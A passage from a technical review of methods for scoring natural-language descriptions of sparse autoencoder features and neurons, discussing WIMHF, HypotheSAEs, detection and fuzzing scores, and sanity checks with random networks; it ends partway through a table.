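Dugan and colleagues also checked whether a higher score meant a more useful description. For each feature, they had Gemini rewrite documents to remove only what the description named, and measured how much the detector's output changed. They compared this with the change from setting the feature to zero. If the description is right, the two changes should agree. The Spearman correlation between the two changes was 0.78 for the quarter of features with the lowest scores (0.700 to 0.707) and 0.87 for the quarter with the highest (0.750 to 0.866).

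This is better evidence than most scores have, because the rewriting doesn't use the judge's predictions. But the comparison covers only 124 features, all of which had passed the threshold. Features that respond to a single word may also be easier to describe and to edit out, which would produce the same pattern.

The snippets may help the judge too much. As in fuzzing, they have marks on the words that activate the feature, and a silent document has a mark on a random word. If the description is "the word 'thorough'" and the mark is on "the", the judge can easily tell that the document is silent. Documents that activate the feature more strongly may also have more marked words, which could reveal their bin regardless of the description.

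Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions tend to be too broad. For example, if a feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" appears nowhere else in the dataset, the description "the word Tom" gets a perfect score. In an informal check, they had language models turn some descriptions into search patterns and compared the matches with the features' activations. About half of the descriptions were almost perfect, with an F1 of at least 0.995, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

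### Silent texts that are hard to rule out

A more direct way to catch overly broad descriptions is to test them on texts where the feature doesn't fire but that resemble texts where it does. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does this with examples that activate a different feature with a similar decoder direction. The judge reads a description and an excerpt and answers whether the feature fires. The researchers use the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No" to measure how strongly it favors "Yes".

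They summarize these answers with AUROC (also called AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen firing example gets a higher value than a randomly chosen silent one. AUROC doesn't need a cutoff between yes and no, so a judge that rates every example as a likely yes can still do well if it rates the firing examples higher than the silent ones.

The table averages the results for randomly chosen features over eight language models, with Qwen and Mistral taking turns as explainer and judge.

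| Explainer and judge | AUROC, random silent examples | AUROC, similar silent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen describes, Mistral judges | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral describes, Qwen judges | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Guessing scores 0.5, so the harder examples cut the margin over guessing by about a third in one arrangement and about two-fifths in the other. Many descriptions identify roughly the right subject but don't distinguish the feature from its neighbors.

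The harder examples can also change a study's conclusions. With random silent examples, the paper's change to autoencoder training raised scores for the most important features in six of the eight models, whichever model was the explainer, though one of the six improved only slightly. With similar silent examples and Mistral as the explainer, two of those six gains disappeared. GPT-2's score fell from 0.63 to 0.62 instead of rising from 0.67 to 0.72.

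People can take the same kind of test. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), annotators read a description and two texts with similar meanings, then chose the text that activated the feature. The share of correct choices estimates the same quantity as AUROC, the chance of ranking a text that activates the feature above one that doesn't. But the activating texts all had high activations, so the test doesn't measure whether a description also covers texts that activate the feature more weakly.

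### Scoring a feature without describing it

Paulo and Belrose wanted to separate the clarity of a feature from the quality of its description, so they adapted existing tests to work without a description. They compared the results with people's judgments on similar tasks.

In an odd-one-out test, the judge reads several texts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and tries to pick the odd one out. If it succeeds much more often than chance, the texts that activate the feature have something recognizable in common, even if nobody has put it into words.

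Using the odd-one-out test alongside fidelity would help with the 12 or so features per dataset that WIMHF drops. It would be worth generating more candidate descriptions for features that did well on the test but had low fidelity, but probably not for those that did badly on both.

A high score on an odd-one-out test wouldn't show what the feature means, and it could be misleading if the firing texts were only those on which the feature fires most strongly. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in the top sentences for random directions in BERT as often as in those for its neurons, so the random directions would probably have scored high on an odd-one-out test with those sentences too.

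### Which statistics notice a bad description

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 statistics with their missing labels test, which imitates a description that is too narrow, and their extra labels test, which imitates one that is too broad. A statistic passed if the score fell noticeably in more than 90% of cases on both tests, for both real and simulated neurons. Only Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC passed.

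Cosine similarity is like Pearson correlation but doesn't subtract the averages, so it is sensitive to a neuron's average activation. IoU divides the number of inputs with both the activation and the concept by the number with either. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. The table compares some of these with statistics that failed. The last column shows how well each statistic ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Pearson correlation scored highest, at 0.88.

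| Statistic | Score fell, missing labels | Score fell, extra labels | Ranking of correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |

Researchers measure recall when they show people a neuron's top examples and ask whether the description fits. Recall never fell when the description became broader, because the broader description added labels only to inputs that such a study leaves out.

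Precision and balanced accuracy failed, but they ranked descriptions almost as well as F1. The incorrect descriptions in the ranking test belonged to other neurons, so many were probably about something quite different. Even a flawed statistic is enough to reject those. The failures matter more when choosing between similar descriptions of one feature, such as "stop" and "stop after 'don't' or 'won't'".

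Most of the failures involved rare concepts. In the simulations, every statistic except recall detected the extra labels when the concept appeared in more than 10% of inputs. WIMHF's features fire on 12.5% of pairs on average, but features inside language models usually fire on far less than 1% of texts.

Whether a statistic passes also depends on the inputs. Pearson correlation passed on all inputs but failed on the top-and-random sample, and the same can happen to other statistics. Suppose a feature fires on 1% of texts, and a description fits all of those texts and an equal number of silent ones, so half of its matches are wrong. Here are the scores on the whole dataset and on a sample with equal numbers of firing and random silent texts.

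| Statistic | All texts | Equal numbers of firing and silent texts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| AUROC | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.995 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.70 | 0.990 |

On the sample with equal numbers of firing and silent texts, no statistic reveals that the description is too broad, because only about one in a hundred random silent texts fits it. Detection, HypotheSAEs' F1 and the AUROC test all use samples in which firing texts are far more common than in the dataset. To catch broad descriptions of rare features, a researcher must either include silent texts that resemble the firing ones or weight the sampled texts to match the whole dataset.

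The last table compares the main methods.

| Method | What the judge provides | Statistic | Silent inputs | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIMHF's fidelity | Which response fits better, or neither | Pearson correlation | Left out | Descriptions that also fit silent pairs |
| Simulation | An activation for every token | Pearson correlation | Some, from random texts | Broad descriptions, when top texts dominate the sample |
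| Detection | Yes or no for a text | Accuracy | Random texts | Descriptions that are right about the subject but miss the exact context |
| Fuzzing | Yes or no for marked words | Accuracy | Usually wrong marks in firing texts | Descriptions that name the right words but not when they fire the feature |
| HypotheSAEs' F1 | Yes or no for a text | F1 | Half of the sample is negative examples | Low precision over the whole dataset |
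| Quantile scoring | A level of strength | Spearman correlation | One bin of silent documents | Conditions that the dataset never varies |
| AUROC with similar silent texts | How strongly it leans towards yes | AUROC | Random texts and texts that fire a similar feature | How rare the feature is |
| Odd-one-out test | The text that doesn't belong | Share of correct choices | One in each group | What the feature means |

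## What descriptions that passed the test have been used to find

Movva and colleagues list every description that WIMHF kept, along with how strongly its feature is related to people's choices.

| Dataset | Descriptions kept, out of 32 | Of these, features that predict people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 |
| Reddit | 25 | 12 |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 |
| PRISM | 23 | 13 |
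| LMArena | 22 | 7 |
| Tulu 3 | 19 | 15 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16 | 7 |
| Total | 160 of 224 | 98 |

By this count, 71% of features got a description that passed. The comparison with simpler kinds of feature gives a lower figure of 61%, from an average of 19.6 out of 32, or about 137 in total. Movva and colleagues don't explain the difference. Chance variation in the judge's labels is an unlikely cause. Even if every description had a 50% chance of passing, two independent rounds of scoring would usually differ by 11 passes or fewer, and here the difference is 23. A change in the setup is more likely, such as different autoencoders or a different number of candidate descriptions.

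The comparison should still be sound, because all three kinds of feature were described and scored using the same procedure. Excluding near-duplicates, the autoencoder still has the most passes, at 18.0, compared with 10.7 for raw embedding dimensions and 4.6 for principal components. But the same two models wrote and judged all the descriptions, so a mistake that both tend to make would go undetected in this comparison.

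### Checking descriptions against people's own reasons

Some of Community Alignment's annotators wrote down why they preferred a response. WIMHF never uses these notes, so Movva and colleagues could check its descriptions against them. For 5,000 random pairs, they gave GPT-5 the annotator's note and the descriptions of the pair's four active features, without the responses, and asked whether the note mentioned any of those features. GPT-5 found a match for 60.4% of notes, compared with 33.3% when the descriptions came from four random inactive features.

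For example, one annotator loved "the idea of an alternative lifestyle in the bohemian quarter", and that note matched the feature for off-the-beaten-path options. Another found a cycling route easier to follow as a list, which matched the feature for lists and prose. Every feature matched at least 32 of the 5,000 notes.

This is the best outside evidence for the descriptions, since the notes came from people who knew nothing about the features. However, part of the gap between 60.4% and 33.3% may arise because common features are more likely to be among the four active ones, and some of them have descriptions that would suit many notes. "Directly answers prompts with concrete, practical suggestions" fires on 24% of pairs, while "doesn't discuss food or cooking" fires on 7%. The active features could therefore match more often even if they fired on the wrong pairs. Comparing each set of active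 features with a note from a different pair would remove this effect.

The check also ignored direction, so it couldn't catch a description that got its feature's direction backwards. A low match rate wouldn't have proved the descriptions wrong, because the notes are short and people often don't know why they chose something.

The three outside researchers who found all 47 descriptions clear also rated whether each would help them understand what people prefer, and the median answer was yes for 41. These ratings show that the descriptions are readable and seem useful, but not that they are accurate, since a clear description of the wrong feature would have received the same ratings.

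### Repeating the procedure

If a description reflects something real in the data, a similar one should appear when researchers repeat the procedure. Movva and colleagues repeated it on HH-RLHF, once with a different embedding model and once with a different random seed for the autoencoder. They matched each feature to the feature in the other run whose description was most similar.

Some matches are close. A feature described as "explicitly references physical harm, punishment, or death" matched one from the other embedding model described as "explicitly talks about harming, hurting, or causing suffering to others". Others are looser. A feature for withholding instructions for a harmful or rude action matched one for brief answers without concrete suggestions.

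Movva and colleagues print five matches for each test but don't report an overall rate of agreement. Every feature has a most similar counterpart in the other run, even if the two have little in common. Many of HH-RLHF's features are about refusing, deflecting or asking for clarification, so even unrelated features could have similar descriptions. Correlating the activations of matched features on the same pairs would be a stricter test, because it would show whether both features respond to the same differences. The printed matches make it unlikely that the descriptions are accidents of one training run, but they don't show how many features would reappear in another run.

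### Predicting which response people choose

WIMHF's features also predict people's choices fairly well. Across five datasets, a regression on their activations had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model, a language model trained to predict which response people prefer. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's gain over guessing (an AUC of 0.5) on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF.

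These figures are evidence about the features, not their descriptions. The regression used only activations, apparently including those of features whose descriptions had failed the test, so its AUC would have been the same even if all of GPT-5's descriptions had been wrong.

The same problem affects the comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), a 2025 method by Findeis and colleagues that doesn't learn features first. A language model is given some pairs and the choices people made, and proposes principles that would justify those choices (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*). A model then applies the principles to other pairs.

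Movva and colleagues took the top ten features from each method on five datasets and counted how many significantly predicted people's choices. They tested each method's features separately and then tested both sets together, which penalizes a feature that duplicates one from the other method.

| Dataset | WIMHF, separately | ICAI, separately | WIMHF, together | ICAI, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
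| LMArena | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Total, out of 50 | 43 | 28 | 34 | 21 |

WIMHF found more on every dataset except PKU-SafeRLHF, where the methods tied in the separate tests and ICAI did better in the joint test. But the comparison probably favors WIMHF, because a language model labelled the pairs for ICAI's principles, while WIMHF apparently used its features' activations. If a description has a fidelity of 0.5 and its errors are unrelated to people's choices, its labels will be half as strongly correlated with those choices as the activations are, so reaching the same significance would take about four times as many pairs. Labelling the pairs from WIMHF's descriptions too would have made the comparison fairer.

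WIMHF's descriptions are also more specific than ICAI's principles, which tend to be broad, such as answering "with creativity and clarity". None of ICAI's principles captured LMArena users' preference for unsafe responses or for headings and lists. Movva and colleagues suggest that the two methods could complement each other.

### What people seem to prefer

When GPT-5-mini applied 12 of the descriptions directly to pairs from five datasets, several preferences changed direction between them. Flippant jokes raised a response's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly preferred an informal tone, but the largest effect on PRISM was a dislike of informality. Reddit users favored responses that took a critical stance, but Community Alignment's annotators did not. Developers often train on a mixture of such datasets, so some of the preferences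 may cancel out.

These results depend on how GPT-5-mini interprets each description. Clifford and colleagues had different language models apply the same ICAI principles to the same pairs. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favored 73% of the time, compared with 81% for repeated labels from one model and 50% for guessing. GPT-5-mini labelled all five datasets, so a change of judge is unlikely to explain the differences between them, but another model might find effects of a different size.

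Within a single dataset, a reader can tell what each effect is about only from the feature's description, and this can be confusing. On Reddit, the feature "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" raises the win rate by 29 percentage points, while "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lowers it by 10. Both figures control for length. The descriptions sound almost the same, so the features must differ in some way that the descriptions leave out.

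An accurate description can also suggest the wrong conclusion. Emphasizing sustainability lowers a response's win rate on Community Alignment by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to what the users had asked. Indifference to the environment seems less likely to explain the result, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. The researchers warn that a model trained on these choices could learn to avoid the subject even where it matters.

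### Changing the labels on unsafe votes

The feature described as "refuses user's request" has the strongest effect on LMArena, lowering a response's win rate by 31 points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the largest activations and found that the refusals were mostly appropriate. The requests were toxic, and voters overwhelmingly chose the other response, which often complied.

They then reversed people's votes on up to 1,000 of the pairs with the largest activations, so that the refusal counted as the preferred response. They trained reward models on the original and altered data and tested them on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Accuracy on its safety questions rose from 8.9% with the original votes to 46.2% with 1,000 votes reversed. The accuracy expected from guessing is 25%. Accuracy on the other questions, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change noticeably.

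LMArena also uses its votes to rank chatbots. Reversing the same 1,000 votes moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on its Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Movva and colleagues chose these pairs by the feature's activation, not by its description, so a completely wrong description would have led to the same 1,000 reversals and the same reward model. The description helped people notice a feature they might want to act on, but they still had to read the pairs, because "refuses user's request" doesn't specify that the requests were harmful. If the feature had tracked needless refusals, reversing the votes would have taught the reward model to prefer those refusals.

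The gain in safety accuracy gives the description some indirect support, because reversing the 1,000 pairs would probably not have raised it so much if they had been about something other than refusing unsafe requests. But this supports the description only for the strongest activations, and the feature fires on 16% of LMArena's pairs. Another description in the same dataset, "produces explicit or erotic content instead of refusing", has an estimated effect of only one point. That is surprising if voters dislike refusals as much as the first feature suggests, and is another reason to read the pairs before acting on a description.

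Descriptions played a similar role in an experiment on personalization. Community Alignment's annotators generally disliked prose where a list was possible, but Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of them preferred it. The feature's description showed that it was about formatting, which is safer to personalize than politics. The researchers then used the feature's activations, not its description, to fit each annotator's preference on this feature alone from up to 16 of their conversations, which raised AUC by up to 1.1%.

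### Testing the descriptions on new texts

HypotheSAEs provides more direct evidence because its final test on held-out texts uses labels made from the descriptions instead of activations. Movva and colleagues compared it with NLParam and HypoGeniC, the two methods that refine descriptions over several rounds, and with BERTopic, which groups similar texts into topics. Each method produced 20 descriptions per dataset. The table shows how many were significant, with the overall predictive score in brackets (AUC for headlines and speeches, $R^2$ for reviews).

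| Method | News headlines | Yelp reviews | Congressional speeches | Total significant, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) | 20 |

Headlines that referred to being surprised or shocked got more clicks, and those that asked the reader a question got fewer. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but with descriptions such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which more or less restates the rating. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

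Some findings from HypotheSAEs also went beyond an earlier study of congressional speeches, which had listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other. Counts of these phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 descriptions from a larger run raised this to 0.74. Of the 33 descriptions, 28 remained significant after controlling for the phrases.

This test shows that a description is useful for prediction, which it can be without matching its feature. But the two are related, since for 17 of 20 features from the Yelp reviews, the description with the highest F1 out of ten predicted ratings better than the one with the lowest. Because this compares only the extremes, it is better evidence that F1 can be used to reject bad descriptions than that small differences in F1 matter. Choosing candidates by the $R^2$ between labels and activations instead gave descriptions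 that predicted about equally well.

Movva and colleagues also ran a test with known answers. They marked a Wikipedia article as positive if it belonged to any of five topics, then checked whether HypotheSAEs recovered those topics.

| Actual topic | Description | F1 against the topic's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| *The Simpsons* episodes | is about episodes of *The Simpsons* | 0.92 |
| Roads in the northeastern United States | is about a New York State Route | 0.71 |
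| Atlantic tropical cyclones | is about hurricanes or tropical storms | 0.52 |
| Musical performers, groups and composers | is about a rock band or a musical act | 0.39 |
| Battles and conflicts since 1800 | is about a historical battle | 0.36 |

All five descriptions have roughly the right subject, but several are too broad or too narrow. A language model that compared only the wording rated the hurricane description a perfect match, although the description's F1 was 0.52. A description can therefore seem correct and still pick out rather different texts.

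### Starting from descriptions instead of features

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses autoencoder features to study how chatbots' responses differ. Its findings include politeness habits, such as closing with an offer of further help, and garbled special characters, which few people would have thought to look for. The main argument for learning features before describing them is that this can reveal such unexpected differences.

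The opposite approach is to have a language model propose the descriptions first. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, ask a model for reasons someone might choose each of two options, then condense the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as how private an action is. A model compares options on each dimension, which gives every option a score. The researchers then find the direction in embedding space that best predicts those scores:

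$$v_k = \arg\min_{v} \sum_{x,a} \big(s_k(x,a) - v^\top \phi(x,a)\big)^2 + \alpha_k \lVert v \rVert^2$$

Here $s_k(x,a)$ is the score of option $a$ in situation $x$ on dimension $k$, $\phi(x,a)$ is the option's embedding, and the last term discourages large weights. This method starts with a description in words and fits a direction to it, which is the reverse of the order in WIMHF.

In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, preference models restricted to these directions predicted new choices better than models restricted to random directions. Participants could also correct what the model had inferred about them, which improved its predictions further. WIMHF does not let the people who made the choices reject a description.

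The method did less well at capturing how chatbot responses vary. Its 15 dimensions captured 6% of the variance in the responses' embeddings, which is 14% of the most that any 15 directions could capture. For films, wines and moral dilemmas, they captured between 47% and 58% of that maximum. This suggests that a language model's guesses miss much of what distinguishes responses, although much of the variance may be differences in topic, because Wojtowicz and colleagues measured it between options drawn at random from the whole collection. WIMHF largely removes differences in topic by comparing answers to the same prompt.

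### Findings that later studies dispute

HypotheSAEs has done worse in some later comparisons. *HypoForge* (2026) gave several methods a research problem and a data source, and scored their hypotheses against a reference set. HypotheSAEs matched 21% of the references, while simply asking a language model matched 52%. However, a language model may be able to guess many of the references from general knowledge, and a method could find real patterns in the data but score poorly because the references didn't include them.

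Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*. They examined one of the strongest findings from the congressional speeches, that speakers who say "I ask unanimous consent" tend to be Republicans. In Movva and colleagues' data, speeches that fit this description were 30 percentage points more likely to come from a Republican.

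The phrase is a procedural request, and speakers from the majority party make it most often. In Sengupta and colleagues' version of the data, 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. When they controlled for the session, the phrase no longer predicted party, and in sessions with a Democratic majority the relationship reversed. The description was accurate and the prediction held on new speeches from the same period, but the link between phrase and party reflected which party was in charge.

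Their own system, ExperiGen, looks for such problems automatically. One language-model agent proposes a hypothesis, and another tests it, controls for other variables and returns the results so that the first can revise it. Sengupta and colleagues report that ExperiGen found two to four times as many significant hypotheses as earlier methods. Reviewers rejected fewer than 5% of its hypotheses, compared with 20% to 25% of those from the earlier methods.

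ExperiGen also predicted outcomes more accurately than HypotheSAEs, though the size of its lead varied. On a deception task, GPT-4o's predictions were 78% accurate with ExperiGen's hypotheses, 62.9% with those from HypotheSAEs, and 65% without any hypotheses. Most datasets in that task's benchmark have fewer than 1,000 examples, which is very few for training an autoencoder. On congressional speeches, with 40,000 training examples, ExperiGen scored 79.4% and HypotheSAEs came second with 73.9%.

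Controlling for other variables works only if a person or agent thinks of the right ones. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets researchers name the variables before the search begins. In its analysis of congressional speeches, requests for unanimous consent indicate a Republican speaker whether or not these variables are controlled for, and the estimated difference is slightly larger when they are.

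## What a high fidelity score does not show

A high fidelity score does not show that the description is accurate, that it fits only this feature, that a network learned the feature in training, or that the feature makes a network behave as the description suggests. Each of these conclusions needs separate evidence.

### Descriptions that score well and are still inaccurate

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues tested the best of OpenAI's 2023 neuron descriptions, sampling 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on those words or phrases. They also searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron fired, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the description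 covered them.

On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fit their descriptions (precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of the tokens the neurons fired on (recall). One neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

Like "the word stop", a description that is too broad could easily pass OpenAI's test. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The description loses points only if "2001" appears in one of the test's five random excerpts. If a share $n$ of the corpus's excerpts contain it, the chance that at least one of the five does is

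$$1 - (1 - n)^5$$

For one excerpt in a thousand, this is 0.5%. A description with a precision of 0.5 would therefore almost always get a perfect score.

In OpenAI's defense, it had said that such scores applied to a neuron's strongest activations. The audit counted any activation above zero as firing, so descriptions lost recall for missing tokens that barely activated the neuron. But the same rule favored the descriptions on precision, since even slight activation on "Thursday" would have counted as a correct prediction.

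Descriptions of autoencoder features have done better on a similar test. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write prompts that should activate a feature and closely related prompts that shouldn't. They combined the success rates on the two sets with a harmonic mean, as F1 does with precision and recall. On 100 features from Gemma 2 2B, first-draft descriptions scored 82%. DAFI, an agent that revises descriptions for up to ten rounds, raised this to 91%.

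The 82% is the fairer comparison with OpenAI's descriptions, because DAFI could keep revising a description until it passed this test. The test is also a weak measure of recall, because its prompts all stay close to the described subject and so can't be used to find unrelated inputs that also activate the feature.

Experts who read the activating texts were stricter. For *DECODE*, three interpretability researchers used purpose-built software to assess 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. Each expert assigned final categories to only 85 to 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. With this method, between 45% and 51% of the features were classed as well explained, but the classifier was not very accurate, so these percentages are rough.

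A rule based only on scores was worse than the experts at spotting features with no coherent pattern, and classified 58% of those features as well explained. But the rule required an average score of only 0.35, on measures where guessing gives 0.5. A stricter cutoff would have rejected more of these features.

Movva and colleagues don't report an audit of this kind for WIMHF, but one would be easy to run. A language model could write two answers to the same question, one emphasizing sustainability, and the researchers could check whether the sustainability feature fires with the right sign. Repeating this with many pairs would measure how often the feature fires when its description applies. The fidelity test can't measure this because it leaves out pairs on which the feature doesn't fire.

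### Scoring a feature with another feature's description

A description can be accurate and still fit many other features. One control is to score a feature using a description written for a different feature. If that description scores about as well as the feature's own, the feature's own description isn't specific to it.

Huang and colleagues paired OpenAI's descriptions with random neurons. They compared activations with descriptions both directly and through a probe. A probe is a linear classifier that learns to predict, from the activations of one or more neurons, whether a text fits a description. The table gives the F1 scores. In the last three columns, the second row uses the neurons whose own descriptions were most similar to the one being tested.

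| Neurons compared with the description | One neuron, no probe | One, with probe | Two, with probe | Four, with probe | Sixteen, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Neurons with this or a similar description | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Without a probe, the descriptions pass this control easily, so they contain information about their neurons. With 16 neurons and a probe, the advantage almost disappears, with an F1 of 0.73 compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons.

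Swapping descriptions between similar features is a harder test than swapping them at random, because a randomly chosen description is usually about something unrelated. On Reddit, for example, WIMHF kept two features that had very similar descriptions about detailed explanations but opposite effects on a response's win rate. If each description predicted the other feature's activations about as well as those of its own feature, neither could explain why people react to the two features differently.

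Let $z_j$ be the activations of feature $j$ and $\ell_k$ the judge's labels for the same pairs using the description of feature $k$. The margin over the best borrowed description is

$$m_j = r(z_j, \ell_j) - \max_{k \neq j} |r(z_j, \ell_k)|$$

The absolute value is needed because a feature's sign is arbitrary, so a borrowed description that predicts the activations with the opposite sign is just as informative. Movva and colleagues don't report this margin. Testing every feature against every other description would take 297,600 labels per dataset, about six times as many as WIMHF collects now, but borrowing from only the three most similar features would take 28,800.

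### One label on a hundred features

In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann counted how often people had given different features the same label. The 722 features had only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% shared a label with at least one other feature. "Plural nouns" was the label for 101 features, spread over 18 layers. In their notes, researchers connected some of these features with algebra or scientific writing and others with a noun's position in the sentence, so the features differ in ways the label doesn't describe.

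Ordinary scores can't show when different features share a description. A detection score depends only on a feature's description and on which test texts activate the feature, so it stays the same however many other features the description fits. Two features with the same description that activate on the same test texts must get the same score.

The 82.1% probably overstates the problem for a typical autoencoder. Many of the most common labels are about singular and plural, which suggests that the annotators focused on a narrow part of grammar. Features in different layers may also track the same property as a network processes a sentence, and could then reasonably share a label. McCann expects labels written by language models to collide even more often but did not test any. Counting identical labels can also miss collisions when the wording differs, as it does in WIMHF's three PRISM descriptions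 about not sounding like an AI.

McCann proposes testing a description against features that often fire on the same texts as the one it describes. Let $E(f)$ be the description of feature $f$, and let $g$ be one of $k$ similar features. The judge rates how well the description fits a text $t^+$ that fires only $f$ and a text $t^-$ that fires only $g$. The discrimination score is the average chance that $t^+$ gets the higher rating:

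$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{g} \Pr\big[J(t^+, E(f)) > J(t^-, E(f))\big]$$

A description that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. With eight similar features and four pairs of texts for each, the test takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a detection score. McCann suggests dividing a description's ordinary score by the number of features that have the same label, which takes less compute, but a trivial change of wording would avoid the penalty.

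### Exceptions and hidden mixtures

Comparing similar features can also reveal inputs that one of them misses. An expert using DECODE compared a feature that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", with one that fired only on "state". The first feature seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state". This resembles feature absorption, in which a feature for a general concept does not fire on some cases because a more specific feature fires instead.

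The description "words beginning with 'sta'" fits every text on which the first feature fires, so a test on those texts alone can't reveal that "state" is an exception. Random texts on which the feature doesn't fire reveal this only if they happen to contain "state". The experts put only between 18 and 57 of the 16,384 features in this category, but by default the software offered them only pairs with fairly similar decoder directions.

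A feature may also respond to two unrelated things while its description covers only one. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random test sample may well contain neither, in which case a judge given the description "mentions Socrates" would correctly answer no every time.

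WIMHF avoids this problem by testing on pairs where the feature fires, but an incomplete description can still score high. A description that covers only one of a feature's two equally common meanings, like the travel description that fitted half of the pairs, could score 0.71, more than twice WIMHF's average fidelity.

Zhang and Wang also found that the features responsible for most of an autoencoder's activation tend to have slightly worse descriptions. In tests on more than 600 autoencoders, a judge saw only a feature's description and ranked three texts by how strongly each should activate the feature. Guessing gets the order right one time in six. The judge was right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features with the largest share of total activation, and 64.1% for the others.

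The difference is small and was not significant for two of the seven autoencoder designs. But these features matter most when researchers use an autoencoder to explain a network's output, and an average that counts all features equally slightly overstates their scores.

### Good scores without a trained network

A feature can have a fairly accurate description even if the autoencoder was never trained. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) applied an autoencoder with random weights to Gemma 2 9B, a trained language model, so each feature was an arbitrary direction with a cutoff. Descriptions of these features predicted activations much worse than descriptions of trained features did, but the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was still clearly above zero.

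The researchers scored descriptions on the same texts the explainer had read, which may have inflated all the correlations. But some correlation is likely on new texts too, for the same reason that annotators found patterns in random directions in BERT.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores when the test used only random text fragments, without the ones that activated the feature most strongly. The trained features still outperformed the baselines, especially in early layers.

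In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead replaced the weights of several Pythia language models with random numbers. They trained autoencoders on these models in the usual way and had Llama 3.1 70B describe and test 100 features from each. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped.

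The scores fell nearly to chance only in a separate control, where Heap and colleagues kept the trained network but gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared, so that no word had a stable representation. A network with random weights still responds to the same word in a similar way each time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for the word, and a description that names the word will be correct.

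In that sense the scores were right, because the features really were describable. They just didn't depend on anything the network had learned. Heap and colleagues looked for a measure that would show the difference. Let $p_t$ be the share of a feature's total activation, across its top examples, that falls on token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

The entropy of the tokens a feature fires on is 0 bits if it fires on a single token and 3 bits if it fires equally on eight. Entropy rose in later layers of trained networks, which suggests more abstract features, but generally stayed low in random networks. Fuzzing scores also separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models, so the scores don't always fail to distinguish the two.

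Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In some versions, they froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values. In another, they trained the decoder but kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The table compares these baselines with fully trained autoencoders on four measures, and higher is better on all of them.

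| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
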